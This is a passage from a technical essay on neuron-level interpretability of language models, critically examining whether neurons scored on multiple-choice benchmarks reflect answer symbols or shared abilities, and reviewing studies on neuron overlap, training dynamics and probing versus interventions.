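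The formula makes it possible to estimate how weak the CSQA signal would have to be. This calculation is not in the study, and it assumes that all coefficients come from the same checkpoint and that noise on one benchmark is independent of noise on another. Since a true correlation can't exceed 1, the measured 0.864 implies that the reliabilities of the MMLU and ARC scores multiply to at least 0.75. Neither can therefore be below 0.75. Now suppose that CSQA's true correlation with MMLU is also 0.864. To produce a measured value of 0.029, its reliability would have to be

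$$R_{\text{CSQA}}\le\left(\frac{0.029}{0.864\times\sqrt{0.75}}\right)^2\approx0.0015$$

Chance scores on CSQA have a standard deviation of about 0.021. With a reliability of 0.0015, the neurons' true scores would have a standard deviation of less than 0.001, so there would be practically no real differences between neurons. Even for a true correlation of 0.3, that standard deviation would have to be below about 0.003.

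That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study, in which Nakagi and colleagues report that the distributions of scores in the later layers moved upwards on every benchmark, including CSQA, and that some neurons became specialised for each task. Noise may have reduced the correlation somewhat, but it is unlikely to have hidden a strong one. The value of 0.029 could be due to chance, because if the scores were unrelated and the 4,096 neurons independent, the correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.016.

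A simple check would be to split each benchmark's test questions in half, score every neuron on both halves, and correlate the two sets of scores. If CSQA scores from one half predicted those from the other, the differences between neurons would be reliable, and the low correlation with MMLU would reflect a real difference between the tasks.

### Where HellaSwag fits

HellaSwag helps separate ability from answer format because it tests common sense and uses letters as answers. Its subject matter is closer to that of CSQA than to that of MMLU or ARC.

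| Pair | Answer symbols | Main abilities tested | Correlation in OLMo-2, layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU and ARC | Same letters | Both academic knowledge | 0.864 |
| MMLU and HellaSwag | Same letters | Different | Moderately positive |
| ARC and HellaSwag | Same letters | Different | Moderately positive |
| MMLU and CSQA | Letters and digits | Different | 0.029 |
| ARC and CSQA | Letters and digits | Different | 0.027 |
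| HellaSwag and CSQA | Letters and digits | Both common sense | None reported |

The three pairs with the same symbols are the only ones that are positively correlated. If the correlations mainly reflected abilities, HellaSwag should have correlated most strongly with CSQA, since both are described as testing common sense. This is the best evidence in the study for the symbol explanation, although one can object that "common sense" is a loose label and that continuing a scene about weightlifting may have little in common with naming the head of a colony.

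HellaSwag's moderate correlations also count against the simplest version of the symbol explanation. If only the letters mattered, and neurons responded to them equally strongly on every test, HellaSwag should correlate with MMLU about as highly as ARC does, but its correlation is lower.

Low accuracy is one possible explanation for a moderate correlation, which could arise even if exactly the same neurons track the model's chosen letter on both HellaSwag and MMLU. Suppose neurons track only that letter, and their scores against it have a standard deviation of 0.15 on both tests. If the model is 60% accurate on both, the neurons' scores against the correct letter would correlate at 0.92. If its accuracy on HellaSwag is only 35%, the HellaSwag scores shrink so much that noise makes up more than half of their variance, and the correlation falls to 0.63. If low accuracy is the cause, the correlation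 should rise as the model gets better at HellaSwag, which researchers could check with later checkpoints.

Another possibility is that some neurons respond to letters only on certain kinds of question. The model might settle on an answer earlier when it recalls a fact than when it compares four continuations, so different neurons would carry the choice in layer 25. Some neurons would then carry it on both HellaSwag and MMLU because of the letters, while others would carry it only on MMLU because the tasks differ. This mixed explanation fits the correlations at least as well as one based on symbols alone.

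### Swapping the answer symbols

The most direct way to separate the effect of symbols from that of abilities is to ask the same questions with different symbols. Researchers would run MMLU and CSQA with both letters and digits, then recompute the correlations. They would need to change the instruction and the five solved examples to match, and could drop one wrong option from each CSQA question so that both tests have four options per question.

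The table gives the expected results if neurons in the chosen layer mostly track the symbol the model writes, take part in an ability that only one of the tests requires, or track the correct option's position in the list.

| Pair | Written symbol | Separate abilities | Option's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU with letters, MMLU with digits | Near zero | High | High |
| MMLU with letters, CSQA with letters | High | Near zero | High |
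| MMLU with letters, CSQA with digits | Near zero | Near zero | High |

Nakagi and colleagues have run only the comparison in the last row, which, unlike the other two, can't distinguish a difference in symbols from a difference in abilities.

The two versions of MMLU should use different questions. Otherwise, chance patterns in the sample, such as the first option being correct for most law questions, would appear in both versions and raise the correlation. Comparing two separate samples of questions with lettered options would show how high the correlation can get when only the questions differ.

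Wiegreffe and colleagues have already released code for running MMLU and HellaSwag questions with different answer symbols, and researchers could record single neurons while the model answers the same prompts. They would have to check that the model's accuracy doesn't fall much with the new symbols, because lower accuracy would weaken the correlation.

Results may also differ between models. When Wong and colleagues shuffled the option letters, the internal arrangement of the options changed considerably in Qwen3 8B but depended more on list order in Llama 3.2 3B. Neurons might therefore lose their scores when the symbols change in a model like Qwen but keep them in one like Llama.

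Wiegreffe and colleagues' copying task would be a useful addition because the model only has to match a colour to its letter, which needs no scientific knowledge. If neurons' scores on this task correlated with their MMLU scores about as highly as their ARC scores do, the 0.864 correlation between MMLU and ARC scores would not be evidence of shared knowledge. A much lower correlation would mean that MMLU and ARC have something in common beyond the answer letters.

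## Other evidence on shared and separate neurons

Researchers can list the highest-scoring neurons for each of two tasks and count how many are on both lists, instead of correlating the scores of all neurons. Nakagi and colleagues don't report such counts for their benchmarks, but others have for different tasks and models. The lists share almost no neurons in some models and more than a third in others. The results depend on the models and tasks, but also on how researchers choose the neurons and how much overlap they expect by chance.

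### Counting shared neurons

Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of the $k$ top-ranked neurons for two tasks. Two measures of overlap are common:

$$s=\frac{|A\cap B|}{k},\qquad J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}=\frac{s}{2-s}$$

The one-sided overlap $s$ is the share of either list that also appears on the other. The Jaccard index $J$ is the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons across both lists. If two lists of 1,000 neurons have 200 in common, $s$ is 20% and $J$ is 11%.

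The overlap expected by chance depends on the length of the lists. Two random lists that each contain 1% of all neurons have a one-sided overlap of 1% on average, and for lists of 10% the average is 10%. An overlap of 12% would therefore be far above chance for the 1% lists but only slightly above it for the 10% lists.

Two tasks can have highly correlated neuron scores but different top neurons. If the scores followed a two-dimensional bell curve with a correlation of 0.864, the value for MMLU and ARC, the two lists of the top 1% would share about half their neurons, and the lists of the top 10% almost two-thirds. Real scores may not follow this curve, and a few neurons with extreme scores on both tasks could make the top lists almost identical.

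Zhang and colleagues counted shared neurons in the encoders of T5 and Switch Transformer in 2023. They used 576 narrow classification problems. In 529 of them, the label is which of two meanings a word has in a sentence, and in 39 it is whether a factual statement is true. The other eight come from standard tests of language understanding. For each problem, they ranked the texts by a neuron's highest activation in each text and computed the average precision:

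$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\frac{P_i}{i}$$

Here $P$ is the number of texts with the positive label, $P_i$ is the number of these among the first $i$ texts, and the sum covers only the ranks where a positive text appears. The score is 1 if all the positive texts come first.

Within each layer, problems of the same kind (two about word meanings, for example) shared many more of their top 1% of neurons than problems of different kinds. In networks with random weights, the overlap was about 1% for every combination, as expected by chance. The trained models had groups of specialised neurons, but the groups were not fully separate, since some neurons scored high on both factual statements and language tests.

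### Ranking neurons by their effect on the output

Instead of average precision, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used attribution patching, which estimates each neuron's effect on the answer. They used pairs of prompts that differ slightly and have different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For each neuron $i$, they calculated

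$$\text{attribution}_i=\left(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation and $L$ is the output score of the original answer minus that of the alternative. If the activation is 1.5 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the alternative, and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to $L$, the attribution is 0.2. A neuron that distinguishes the prompts without affecting the answer gets zero. So does a neuron that strongly affects the answer but has the same activation on both prompts.

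The formula estimates the effect of replacing one neuron's activation with its value on the other prompt. It assumes that this effect is proportional to the change in activation, which is only approximately true. Using the formula avoids a separate run for each of more than a million neurons.

Han and colleagues applied the method to the hidden units of six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Of their 46 tasks, eight concern language, 20 formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine physical reasoning and nine social reasoning. These domains correspond to networks in the human brain, although many of the individual tasks have not been tested in a brain scanner. For each task, the researchers selected the top 0.1% of neurons at the last token of the prompt, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

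On average, two tasks in the same domain shared about 23% of the neurons on their lists (a Jaccard overlap of 12.9%), while two tasks in different domains shared about 6% (a Jaccard overlap of 3.0%). When the researchers sorted the tasks into four groups using only these overlaps, the groups nearly matched the four domains.

The paper's results for longer and shorter lists show how much the overlap depends on the cut-off. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the average Jaccard overlap of two random lists.

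| Share of neurons on each list | Same domain | Different domains | Ratio | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.025% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

The domains look mostly separate with short lists, but with lists of 5%, tasks from different domains share nearly as many neurons as tasks from the same domain. Even the 3.0% overlap between domains is about 60 times what chance would produce. The same data can therefore support both the claim that domains use largely different neurons and the claim that they share far more neurons than chance would predict.

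The averages also give formal reasoning a large weight, because its 20 tasks form 190 of the 290 within-domain pairs. The overlap is 14.2% for formal reasoning and 8.6% for social reasoning.

To test whether the neurons matter, Han and colleagues selected the top neurons for one task and overwrote their activations while the model did another task. They took the new values from the second task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks were from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they were not. Within domains, the loss ranged from 32.0 points for formal reasoning to 7.9 for social reasoning. Giving the four domains equal weight would reduce the average same-domain loss to about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference between same-domain and cross-domain losses was not statistically significant.

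The size of these losses also depends on the intervention, because values from the alternative prompt push the model towards a wrong answer. In Qwen2.5 32B, overwriting neurons with these values caused a loss of 32.9 points within formal reasoning, while setting the same neurons to zero caused a loss of only 6.2. Zeroing still did much more harm within the domain than outside it, so the separation doesn't depend on the stronger intervention.

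### Subject or prompt format

The tasks in a domain often share a format as well as a subject. Seven of the nine physical tasks use one template, with two solved examples and a short label such as "floats" or "sinks" as the answer. All the arithmetic tasks require a number as the answer. Neurons that help produce a certain kind of answer could therefore make a domain look more unified than it is.

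Han and colleagues checked whether similar wording or meaning in the prompts could explain the overlaps. They grouped the tasks by shared neurons and by text similarity, and compared each grouping with the four domains. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78. The best text measure, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, scored 0.39. The link between domain and neuron overlap persisted after they controlled for text similarity, though it was weakest with the sentence-meaning measure.

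These checks compare the text of the prompts, not the kind of answer the prompts require. Three of the social tasks allow a better test because, like the physical tasks, they use two solved examples and a short label. If the format determines which neurons matter, these three should share more neurons with the physical tasks than with the other social tasks.

*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It compares seven tasks in seven models: three law tests (from China, the United States and Switzerland), medicine, everyday physics, mathematical word problems and translation. The study scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability, then selects the top 0.5%. It also counts units that compute attention queries and keys as neurons, so its counts cover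 more than the feed-forward blocks.

In most of the models, the three law tests shared relatively many neurons. Onami and colleagues suggest that some neurons support legal reasoning in several jurisdictions. But in four models, the law tests also shared many neurons with medicine and everyday physics. All five tests are multiple-choice, so the overlap could also come from neurons that help to select an option and write its symbol. GPT-OSS-20B is an exception, because its law neurons overlapped mainly with those for mathematics and medicine.

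A clearer way to study format is to keep the fact the same and change only how it is tested. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) does this with facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". The model had to answer an open question, fill in a blank, choose from several options or judge whether a statement was true. For each combination of fact and format, the researchers trained a mask to select neurons and attention heads whose removal should harm performance on that combination and nothing else.

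They found such selections in all four models they tested. In the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B, for facts about countries' official languages, zeroing a selection lowered accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%.

This shows that some parts of the process, though not necessarily most of it, are separable by format. The training penalised masks for harming other formats, so it was unlikely to select neurons needed for several formats. The researchers also prevented masks for the same fact from overlapping, although the masks barely overlapped even without this rule. Han and colleagues, who used no such penalty, found that arithmetic in digits and in words used many of the same neurons. Both findings can be true if a calculation has some parts that are shared across formats and others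 that depend on the format.

Elhelo and colleagues found multiple-choice and true-or-false questions harder to isolate than open questions. They scored a removal 0 if it eliminated only the target combination, and higher if the target survived or other combinations suffered. The score averaged 0.21 for formats in which the model judges given answers and 0.11 for formats in which it produces its own. If this also holds for neurons with high MMLU scores, many of them probably have roles outside multiple-choice tests.

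The separation also depends on whether the model reasons before answering. On a set of landmark facts in Gemma 2 9B, removing another format's components lowered accuracy by at most 8% when the model answered directly, but by 11% to 31% when it first reasoned step by step. Elhelo and colleagues infer that a model that reasons first can use components tied to several formats.

### Overlap before any learning

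Tasks can also share top neurons in an untrained network. In *Pre-carved Niches*, a preprint based on two training runs, Li and Li (2026) trained a Pythia model with 410 million parameters from random weights and ran attribution patching after every training step. They measured one-sided overlap in the top 1% of neurons (983) for 14 tasks, so their percentages are not comparable with the Jaccard values above.

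The most important comparison involves two grammar tasks in which a word such as "this" or "these" determines whether the next noun must be singular or plural. One task uses regular plurals, such as "boys", and the other uses irregular ones, such as "axes". Their neuron lists already overlapped by 15.3% before the first training step. A third task puts an adjective before the noun, as in "this bad dish", and its list overlapped with the other two by only about 3%.

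A likely explanation is that attribution patching is sensitive to how the prompts differ. In the first two tasks, the prompts of a pair end with different words, such as "this" and "these". Both tasks use the same few words in this position, so the same random neurons in the first layer respond differently to the two prompts. In the adjective task, both prompts end with the same word. Pythia models run the attention and feed-forward blocks of each layer in parallel, so the first feed-forward block reads only the last token, which is identical in both prompts. This would explain why every first-layer neuron had an attribution of exactly zero on the adjective task.

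Li and Li do not offer this explanation and leave the mechanism open. One of their experiments may contradict the explanation. When they inserted a random word before the noun, the first-layer neurons stayed on the list. The explanation could still be right if the inserted words differed between the two prompts in a pair.

The initial overlap seems larger or smaller depending on the baseline. It is 15 times the 1% expected by chance, but only about 5 times the overlap with the adjective task at the same moment. Li and Li divide it by 4.2%, the average overlap with the adjective task after one training step, and get a ratio of 3.6. That average covers only two pairs of tasks.

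Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found only chance overlap in untrained networks. Their word-meaning problems use hundreds of different words, so a random neuron that separates two meanings of one word would separate those of another only by chance. The grammar tasks, however, share the words that change. An untrained baseline is therefore most important when tasks have similar prompts, as benchmarks with the same answer letters do.

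For comparison, Han and colleagues used GPT-2, a trained model with only 124 million parameters, rather than an untrained network. GPT-2 did well on the language tasks, but on the reasoning tasks it usually preferred the same answer to both prompts of a pair. Its overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap between domains, or 1.6 times without the language tasks. They conclude that the separation of reasoning domains depends on the ability to solve the tasks. But GPT-2 also differs from the large models in size, design and training data. Early checkpoints of OLMo 2 32B, one of the six models, would be a closer comparison.

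Another approach is to remove the neurons that every task needs. Onami and colleagues counted the neurons that appeared on the lists for all seven tasks:

| Model | Neurons on each list | On all seven lists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 8,396 | 474 | 6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5,529 | 316 | 6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4,945 | 359 | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9,338 | 1,310 | 14% |
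| Olmo 3 7B | 5,488 | 1,078 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5,570 | 2,055 | 37% |

If the lists were random, almost no neuron would appear on all seven. The neurons that do may take part in something all the tasks require, such as reading the prompt, or they may have large activations on any text. A list made from ordinary text with no task would help distinguish these explanations.

In both Qwen3 models, zeroing all the neurons on one task's list ruined performance on nearly every task. When the researchers spared the shared neurons, zeroing the rest mostly harmed only that task. In Qwen3 8B, the shared neurons therefore accounted for most of the damage to other tasks, though they made up only 6% of each list.

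However, the accuracies are hard to interpret as lost knowledge. On the two-option everyday physics test, zeroing the test's own list of neurons lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 79% to 0%. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers. Even zeroing random neurons changed some results considerably. On the Swiss law test, it raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 14% to 44% and lowered Gemma 3 12B's from 40% to 7%.

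This result also depends on the cut-off. With lists of 1% of neurons, zeroing any one list ruined almost every task, and with lists of 0.3%, only some tasks had clearly separate neurons. Onami and colleagues chose 0.5% as the main setting because task-specific neurons were clearest there, so the result partly reflects that choice and would need to be confirmed on other tasks or models.

### How sharing changes during training

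The overlap between the two grammar tasks rose mainly in two jumps. In one of Li and Li's runs, it increased by 6.7 percentage points between steps 18 and 19 and by 15.4 points between steps 79 and 80, then stayed between 53% and 61%. The other run had similar jumps at steps 23 to 25 and 74 to 75. Step 80 comes after about 170 million tokens, long before OLMo-2's first checkpoint at 1 billion. Grammar tasks can therefore come to share most of their top neurons before the period that Nakagi and colleagues studied.

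The exact size of the jumps is uncertain. In the first of these runs, Li and Li measured odd and even steps slightly differently, which created an artificial two-step pattern. Both large jumps are between an even and an odd step. But the overlap stayed high after the second jump, so most of the increase must be real. The learning rate was also rising throughout this period. Li and Li argue that this doesn't explain the jumps, but they didn't repeat the training with a different schedule.

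The individual neurons changed much more than the overlap suggests. Over the first 85 steps, 2,303 different neurons were on both lists at some point, and 1,124 of them joined or left at least three times. Only 165 were on both lists at steps 24 and 80.

The four physical tasks developed no comparable structure. Except briefly around step 20, they shared about as many neurons with tasks from other domains as with one another, and the model made little progress on them. Li and Li propose that sharing rises above its initial level only in domains the model is learning. Han and colleagues' findings in GPT-2 agree with this, but both studies used small models that could do little besides language.

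Groups of neurons may take on stable roles earlier in training than single neurons do. Zhang and colleagues trained T5 and Switch Transformer from random weights and divided their neurons into groups called experts. Switch Transformer has these groups by design, while for T5 the researchers grouped neurons that tend to be active together. They ranked the experts by average precision at each checkpoint and correlated the rankings of neighbouring checkpoints. The correlation reached 0.9 after about 15% of training for experts, but only after about 75% for single neurons.

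Averaging over many neurons reduces noise, so any group should look more stable than its members. Zhang and colleagues checked this with random groups, which stabilised later than the experts. The comparison still favours the T5 experts somewhat, because the researchers formed them from the finished model. Many small changes can also add up even when neighbouring checkpoints are highly correlated, as happens with the drift of neurons in a code model.

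The groups also mattered for performance. Adding noise to 10% of the experts in T5's last four layers reduced average accuracy to the level of guessing. Above about 6%, this did more harm than adding noise to the same number of individually top-ranked neurons. Ranking neurons individually can therefore miss those that matter mainly as part of a group.

Elhelo and colleagues tested whether a fact becomes available in all the question formats a model has mastered at about the same time, as it should if the model uses the same stored knowledge for every format. They used 105 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, 230 facts and six formats. They counted a fact as learned in a format when the average probability of the correct answer, adjusted for guessing, passed 0.6, and a format as mastered once the model had learned a quarter of the facts in it. In 47.9% of 1,031 cases, the model knew a fact in one format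 but not yet in another it had mastered. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.3%.

A possible alternative to separate storage is that the model stores each fact once, with varying strength, and needs a stronger memory to answer open questions than multiple-choice questions. A weakly stored fact would then be available only in the easier format, even after the model had mastered both. The results partly fit this account. Facts that the model first learned in a multiple-choice or true-or-false format carried over to most other formats in 3% to 42% of cases, compared with 40% to 90% for facts it first learned in a format where it had to produce the answer.

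Differences in difficulty may not explain everything, though. Elhelo and colleagues found that the log-probability of a correct answer is not just the sum of how well the model knows the fact and how easy the format is. By the end of training, particular combinations of fact and format accounted for 23% of the variance. Some of this could be because probabilities can't exceed 1, which compresses differences between well-known facts in easy formats.

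Liu and colleagues measured when models acquired 91 simple tasks and compared vectors that summarise how a model represents each task while performing it. Tasks with similar vectors tended to have similar accuracy curves during training. However, each vector combines the work of many components, so two tasks with similar vectors need not involve the same neurons. Similar tasks may also be similarly difficult and equally common in the training text, which could produce similar curves by itself.

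### Directions that predict whether an answer is right

A neuron that carries the correct option on every benchmark would be a general signal of correctness. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) looked for such a signal in the hidden state, the vector that a layer passes on. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, they trained linear classifiers to predict whether an answer the model had just written was correct. They used three models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and seven datasets, on subjects including general knowledge, biology and arithmetic.

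Each classifier worked on the dataset it was trained on but usually did much worse on others. The main exceptions were datasets of general-knowledge questions. A classifier trained on six datasets also did worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh. So no single direction reliably separated right answers from wrong ones.

Azizian and colleagues also compared the classifiers' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs were below 0.5, which the researchers describe as nearly orthogonal. But each vector in the main model has 3,584 numbers, and the cosine similarity of random vectors of this length has a standard deviation of only about 0.017. A similarity of 0.3 would therefore indicate that two classifiers have something in common, even if it is too little for one to work in place of the other.

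In another test, they added a penalty that sets many of the classifiers' weights to zero. Most pairs of classifiers then shared less than 15% of their coordinates, while pairs that transferred well shared more than 30%. This measure tends to underestimate sharing, because two classifiers may pick different coordinates that carry the same information. The overlap expected by chance also depends on how many coordinates each classifier keeps.

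This result is compatible with the correlation of 0.864 between MMLU and ARC scores. A probing score depends on which option is correct, while these classifiers predict whether the model has answered correctly. The classifiers also use the coordinates of hidden states rather than hidden units.

### Readable information and effects on the output

The choice of ranking method can change which neurons are listed more than the choice of task does. Li and Li made two lists for each grammar task, one of the neurons with the highest positive attributions and one of those with the largest attributions of either sign. The two lists for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of at most 0.28, while the positive-attribution lists for two different tasks, regular and irregular plurals, had an overlap of about 0.37 at step 85.

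Scores based on what can be read from a neuron's activation can differ even more from scores based on the neuron's effect on the output. If late neurons track the chosen letter but hardly influence the output, probing would suggest extensive sharing, while attribution patching would show none. Conversely, a neuron that distinguishes two sums and affects the answer can have a high attribution score even if its average activation is the same for every answer letter.

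| Researchers | Neurons ranked by | Main comparison | Baseline for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Readable information | Kinds of problem | Untrained network |
| Han and colleagues | Estimated effect | Domains | Other domains; a weaker model |
| Li and Li | Estimated effect | Similar grammar tasks | Two pairs of tasks after one step |
| Onami and colleagues | Estimated effect | Subjects | Random selection |
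| Elhelo and colleagues | Effect on one fact and format only | Formats | None, because masks could not overlap |

For attribution patching, the choice of prompt pairs also determines which kinds of neurons can rank high. On MMLU, researchers could pair a question with a copy in which the correct option has swapped places with another. Only the letter of the correct answer would change, not its content, so the method would find neurons involved in locating the option or writing the letter. If they instead changed a word in the question so that a different option became correct, the method would also find neurons involved in working out the answer.

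Comparing MMLU, ARC and CSQA on both kinds of pair could show where the benchmarks differ. If MMLU and ARC shared many neurons when the options changed places but few when the question changed, their high correlation would mainly reflect how the model selects and writes an answer. If they shared many in both cases, and more than at an early checkpoint, that would be better evidence that they also share part of the reasoning.

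## Whether the model uses the neurons that probes find

A researcher can sometimes read the correct answer from a neuron's activation even if no later part of the model depends on that neuron. To find out whether the model uses the neuron, researchers have to change its activation while the model runs and see how the output changes. Nakagi and colleagues report no such experiment. Other studies, mostly of smaller models and simpler properties than the answer to an exam question, have found that the information researchers can read from a model often differs from the information the model uses.

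### Properties a network encodes without needing them

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network encodes only what its task requires. They trained pre-transformer networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, they kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs are both in the past tense, so tense never varied and couldn't help with the task. They then trained a probe on the network's internal representations to distinguish past from present tense in other sentences.

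In one of the networks, the probe was right 82.8% of the time when the network had trained only on past-tense pairs, and 82.9% when it had trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. With random initial vectors, accuracy fell to about 63% for both versions of the network.

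Ravichander and colleagues also used an artificial task in which the probed property was, by design, irrelevant to the answer. The network saw two strings of letters and had to judge whether both began with the same letter, "a" or "b". The researchers inserted a "c" at a random later position in half the strings, and a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units encoded the "c" less clearly but did about as well on the task. The researchers argue that a probe's failure can therefore be more informative than its success.

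Unlike tense, the correct option letter on a benchmark can't carry over directly from the input, so the model has to work it out. Once the model has chosen a letter, later neurons may respond to that choice by accident. Suppose the choice accounts for 4% of the variance of the vectors that a feed-forward block reads, and the model is always right. A neuron with random input weights still overlaps slightly with the directions that represent the choice. Its pre-activation would typically have a score of about $\sqrt{0.04}=0.2$, provided that many independent directions make up the other 96%. A whole layer could therefore have clearly positive scores even if none of its neurons helps produce the answer.

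### Where probes and interventions disagree

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared the information that can be read from each unit with the information the model uses. They mainly studied a multilingual version of BERT, and their "neurons" are the 768 numbers in a layer's output rather than hidden units. They ranked these units by relevance to a grammatical attribute, such as tense or gender, in three ways. The first ranking uses the weights of a linear classifier. The second uses a classifier that assumes normally distributed activations and adds the most informative unit at each step. The third, which they call Probeless, needs no classifier and ranks units by the difference between their mean activations for, say, past and present verbs. This resembles the probing score but ignores the spread of each unit's activations.

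The bell-curve ranking was best at finding small sets of units from which information could be read, and Probeless usually did worse than the other two rankings. Antverg and Belinkov then changed the top-ranked units inside the running model and counted how often the predicted word changed only in the intended attribute, as when "makes" becomes "made". The table gives this share for layer 12 at the point where changing more units helped little, with the number of units changed in brackets.

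| Attribute | Linear classifier | Bell-curve classifier | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The ranking that best identified small sets of units from which a probe could read information was the worst at finding units that affect the model's output when changed. As controls, the researchers also changed randomly ranked units, which sometimes raised the error rate a little, and the lowest-ranked units, which had no effect.

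However, the design gives Probeless an advantage. To turn a present-tense word into a past-tense one, the intervention shifts each selected unit along the difference between its means for the two tenses. Probeless selects units with large differences, so its units move furthest. The intervention also multiplies the difference by up to eight, which can push the top units far outside their usual range. A model may respond to such a push without depending on the unit's ordinary variation.

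The researchers could often ablate about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2, setting them to zero, without causing more errors. For Spanish gender in that layer, ablating the top 50 Probeless units caused errors in 1% of predictions and never changed only the gender. Pushing the same 50 units caused errors in 49% and changed only the gender in 37%. If ablating a set of neurons has little effect, this is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores them, because other neurons may carry the same information.

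### What "task-specific neurons" can mean

Nakagi and colleagues describe neurons as "contributing substantially to certain tasks", which implies that the model uses them, and as "task-specific", which implies that it uses them more for one task than for others. The scores support only the narrower claim that the neurons' activations depend on the correct option in a particular benchmark. This dependence may be specific to the answer symbols rather than the task.

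The missing experiment would be fairly simple. At OLMo-2's last checkpoint, researchers could take the highest-scoring 1% of neurons in layer 25 and replace each activation with that neuron's average over many questions. This removes information about the particular question but keeps the neuron within its normal range. They would do the same to random neurons from the same layer with similar variance, and in both cases measure accuracy on MMLU and CSQA and how well the model predicts ordinary text. Calling the high-scoring neurons "task-specific" would be justified if replacing them hurt MMLU accuracy much more than the other two measures, and more than replacing the random neurons did.

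Running the experiment at earlier checkpoints would show whether the model starts to depend on the neurons when their scores rise or only later. Later is possible because a model's reliance on whatever carries the information at the time can grow during training, as it does in a code model.

### Interventions on random and selected neurons

In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) introduced skill neurons, neurons whose activations predict a task's label. They concluded that these neurons encode skills the task requires and most likely form in pretraining rather than during later training on the task. They left the question of how skill neurons emerge in pretraining for future work. Scoring neurons at successive checkpoints can help answer it.

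*Neuron Empirical Gradient* (Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga, 2024) intervened on randomly chosen neurons, which shows what to expect of an unselected neuron. Seven models completed factual statements, such as one naming Japan's capital. The researchers shifted each neuron's activation by up to 10 in either direction, in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the correct word.

In Llama 2 7B, about 97% of the sampled neurons changed the probability almost linearly when their activations shifted by up to 2. Roughly half raised the probability and half lowered it. The slope of this relationship is called the "neuron empirical gradient". In BERT base, more than 1,000 neurons had slopes above 0.1, so a shift of one unit changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. Slopes in Llama 2 7B were far smaller, probably around a millionth, judging by the size of the estimation errors that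 Zhao and colleagues report.

Given these results, saying that a model uses a neuron means little unless changing that neuron has a larger effect than changing a random one. Even random neurons can have an effect when shifted together. When Zhao and colleagues shifted many random neurons in Llama 2 7B at once, each in the direction that should raise the correct word's probability, the change became significant with more than about 1,000 neurons. For a fair comparison, researchers who shift selected neurons in helpful directions should shift the random ones in helpful directions too.

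Zhao and colleagues attribute the straight lines to the tendency of any smooth function to look straight over a short distance. If so, the slope should equal the gradient computed by backpropagation. But the two agreed well only after the researchers reversed the gradient's sign for neurons with negative activations. One possible reason is that the researchers' shifts move these neurons further below zero, so that "increasing" an activation means increasing its magnitude. Anyone applying the slopes to gated neurons, which often have negative activations, would first need to resolve this sign discrepancy.

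They also picked the 1, 4 or 16 neurons with the steepest estimated slopes for each fact. Shifting these neurons raised the correct word's probability more than shifting neurons picked by three other methods, but the comparison did not include randomly picked neurons.

### Reading 22 tasks from neurons

The second part of the study uses a benchmark of 22 multiple-choice tasks, most with 8,000 questions, on subjects from grammar to common sense. Without intervening on the model, Zhao and colleagues estimate how strongly each neuron would affect each answer token and train simple probes on these estimates. In one probe, each selected neuron votes for the option on which its estimated effect is highest or lowest, whichever was more common for correct answers in the training questions.

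The table compares this probe with one based on activations, and with Llama 2 7B's own choice of the most probable answer token.

| Task | Model's own answer | Probe on activations | Probe on slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 61% | 61% | 64% |
| Hallucination detection | 52% | 79% | 78% |
| Paraphrase detection | 52% | 83% | 82% |

On paraphrase detection, which asks whether two sentences mean the same, the model did little better than guessing between "yes" and "no", though a probe could answer most questions correctly from its neurons. The model may still have used this information. If it gave "yes" a slightly higher probability when the sentences matched than when they didn't, but preferred "no" overall, its answers would still be close to chance. The probe would correct for that preference.

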